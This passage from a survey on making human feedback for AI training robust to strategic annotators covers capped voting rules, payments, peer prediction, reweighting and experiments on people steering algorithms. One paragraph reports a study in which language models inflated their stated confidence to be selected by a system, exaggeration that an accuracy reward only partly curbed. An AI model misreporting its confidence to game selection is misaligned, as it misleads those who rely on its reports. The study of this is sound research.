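They also describe a drawback. If no report can change an annotator's utility by much, annotators lose almost nothing by reporting at random, so they have no reason to take care. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) addresses this by usually running a private mechanism but, with a small probability, running one that punishes lies instead. Pai and Roth suggest making each person's utility depend directly on their own report. A developer might, for example, give each annotator a personal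 assistant trained on that annotator's labels, so that careless or false answers would make the assistant worse.

### Voting rules that cap each person's pull

Some voting rules limit δ directly. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing one voter changes the score of any alternative by at most L. F dishonest voters can then move a score by at most F × L. The mean and the median both fail this test, because an alternative may have only one voter, whose score then becomes the result however extreme it is.

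Their remedy is to add a penalty to the median. The score of an alternative is the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|,

where θ_n is the score from voter n. With L = 0.1, a lone voter who reports 1,000 produces a score of only 0.1. The same cap holds back honest voters: if nine people all report a score of 1, the result is 0.9, and it takes ten to reach 1. The penalty does the same work as λ in a kernel learner, but it stays fixed while the sum grows, so its effect fades as more people vote.

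People also use rating scales differently, so the full method, Mehestan, first puts everyone's scores on a common scale, again capping how far each voter can move it. If all voters agree apart from their scales, and any two have scored some of the same alternatives, Mehestan recovers the shared preferences once each alternative has more than (8/L)ρ² voters, where ρ is the largest gap between true scores divided by the smallest. With L = 0.1 and true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, each alternative needs more than 1,280 voters, while MultiPref has four per pair.

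Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 alternatives. Setting L to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when all voters were honest and improved it when some were malicious. Co-author Lê-Nguyên Hoang works with the Tournesol Association, which collects volunteers' judgements of online videos.

They leave open whether the method is strategyproof. But capping how far each voter can move a score limits the gain from lying if the developer uses the scores in a penalised policy. Replacing a voter's honest scores with false ones is equivalent to removing one voter and adding another, so it moves a score by at most δ = 2L. With L = 0.005 and β = 0.1, δ is 0.01 and the gain is at most 5% of U.

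### Payments and reweighting

Economists often deter lying with payments. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays the amount by which their report lowers the total utility of everyone else. In the first example, annotator 1's lie lowers annotator 2's utility by 0.5. Annotator 1 would pay 0.5 and be left with 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 they get by being honest.

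*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when a developer maximises welfare without payments, groups that report their own reward models can usually gain by misreporting. For instance, a group can understate how much it likes an acceptable response to make one it prefers more likely. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) derives charges that make honesty each annotator's best strategy while maximising welfare. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, prove that suitable payments make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful without losing its privacy. These schemes all assume that utility converts into money, and a developer who normally pays annotators would have to start charging them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real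 applications.

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't require a known right answer. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs such a payment for comparisons, with a bonus and a penalty that depend on three annotators' reports, and tests it on real data about sushi preferences. Honesty is an equilibrium under the Bradley-Terry model, meaning that an annotator earns the most by being honest as long as the others are honest too. The payment rewards accuracy but doesn't reduce an annotator's interest in the final model, so someone who cares more about the outcome than about the bonus will still lie.

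*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how this can happen, using language models in place of people. The models reported their confidence in their own answers, and a system selected the most confident ones. When only selection was rewarded, they raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the eligible ones got past the cutoff. A reward for accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still got past. The reward removed two thirds of the exaggeration but only about half of its effect on selection, because a small exaggeration is enough to cross a sharp cutoff.

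Developers can also adjust how much each annotator counts. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) change annotators' weights over time so that honest reporting is in their interest. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with following the most accurate annotator grows roughly as √T, rather than in proportion to T as it does under plain averaging. Their evidence comes from simulations. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the annotators in this model want to influence the estimated reward, not the resulting policy.

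*Users as Annotators* (2025) weights and filters unvetted users by showing them responses from two models, one known to be better, and checking which they prefer. This should catch careless users, but a strategic user who lies only about one political topic would probably pass.

### Evidence from people

People change their behaviour to steer algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants acted differently when they believed it would improve their recommendations. Even older participants, whom one might expect to be naive about algorithms, did so. Users of a recommender system like these participants benefit directly from what it learns. Paid annotators may have less reason to lie, because they may never use the model they help to train.

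The person who assigns the work can be strategic as well. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used recorded human judgements to test whether a collector could steer a model even when every annotator was honest. The collector used annotators' past judgements to predict which chatbot replies each would call unsafe, then assigned the replies accordingly. Each annotator judged as many replies as before, and each reply had the same number of judges and the same gender balance among them.

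In one split of the data, 104 people judged three replies each. When the collector chose judges to favour "unsafe", the share of new replies that the trained model flagged was 63 percentage points higher than with random assignments. In another split, the increase was only 5 points. On a separate task, rating hazards in road videos, the collector could raise the model's scores by 3.6 points or lower them by 3.5 on a 100-point scale.

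Limiting each annotator's influence does not prevent this, since nobody in the first experiment supplied more than 1% of the labels and all the labels were sincere. On the road videos, Liu and colleagues reduced the collector's power by setting some assignments in advance, using a rule that ignored past judgements.
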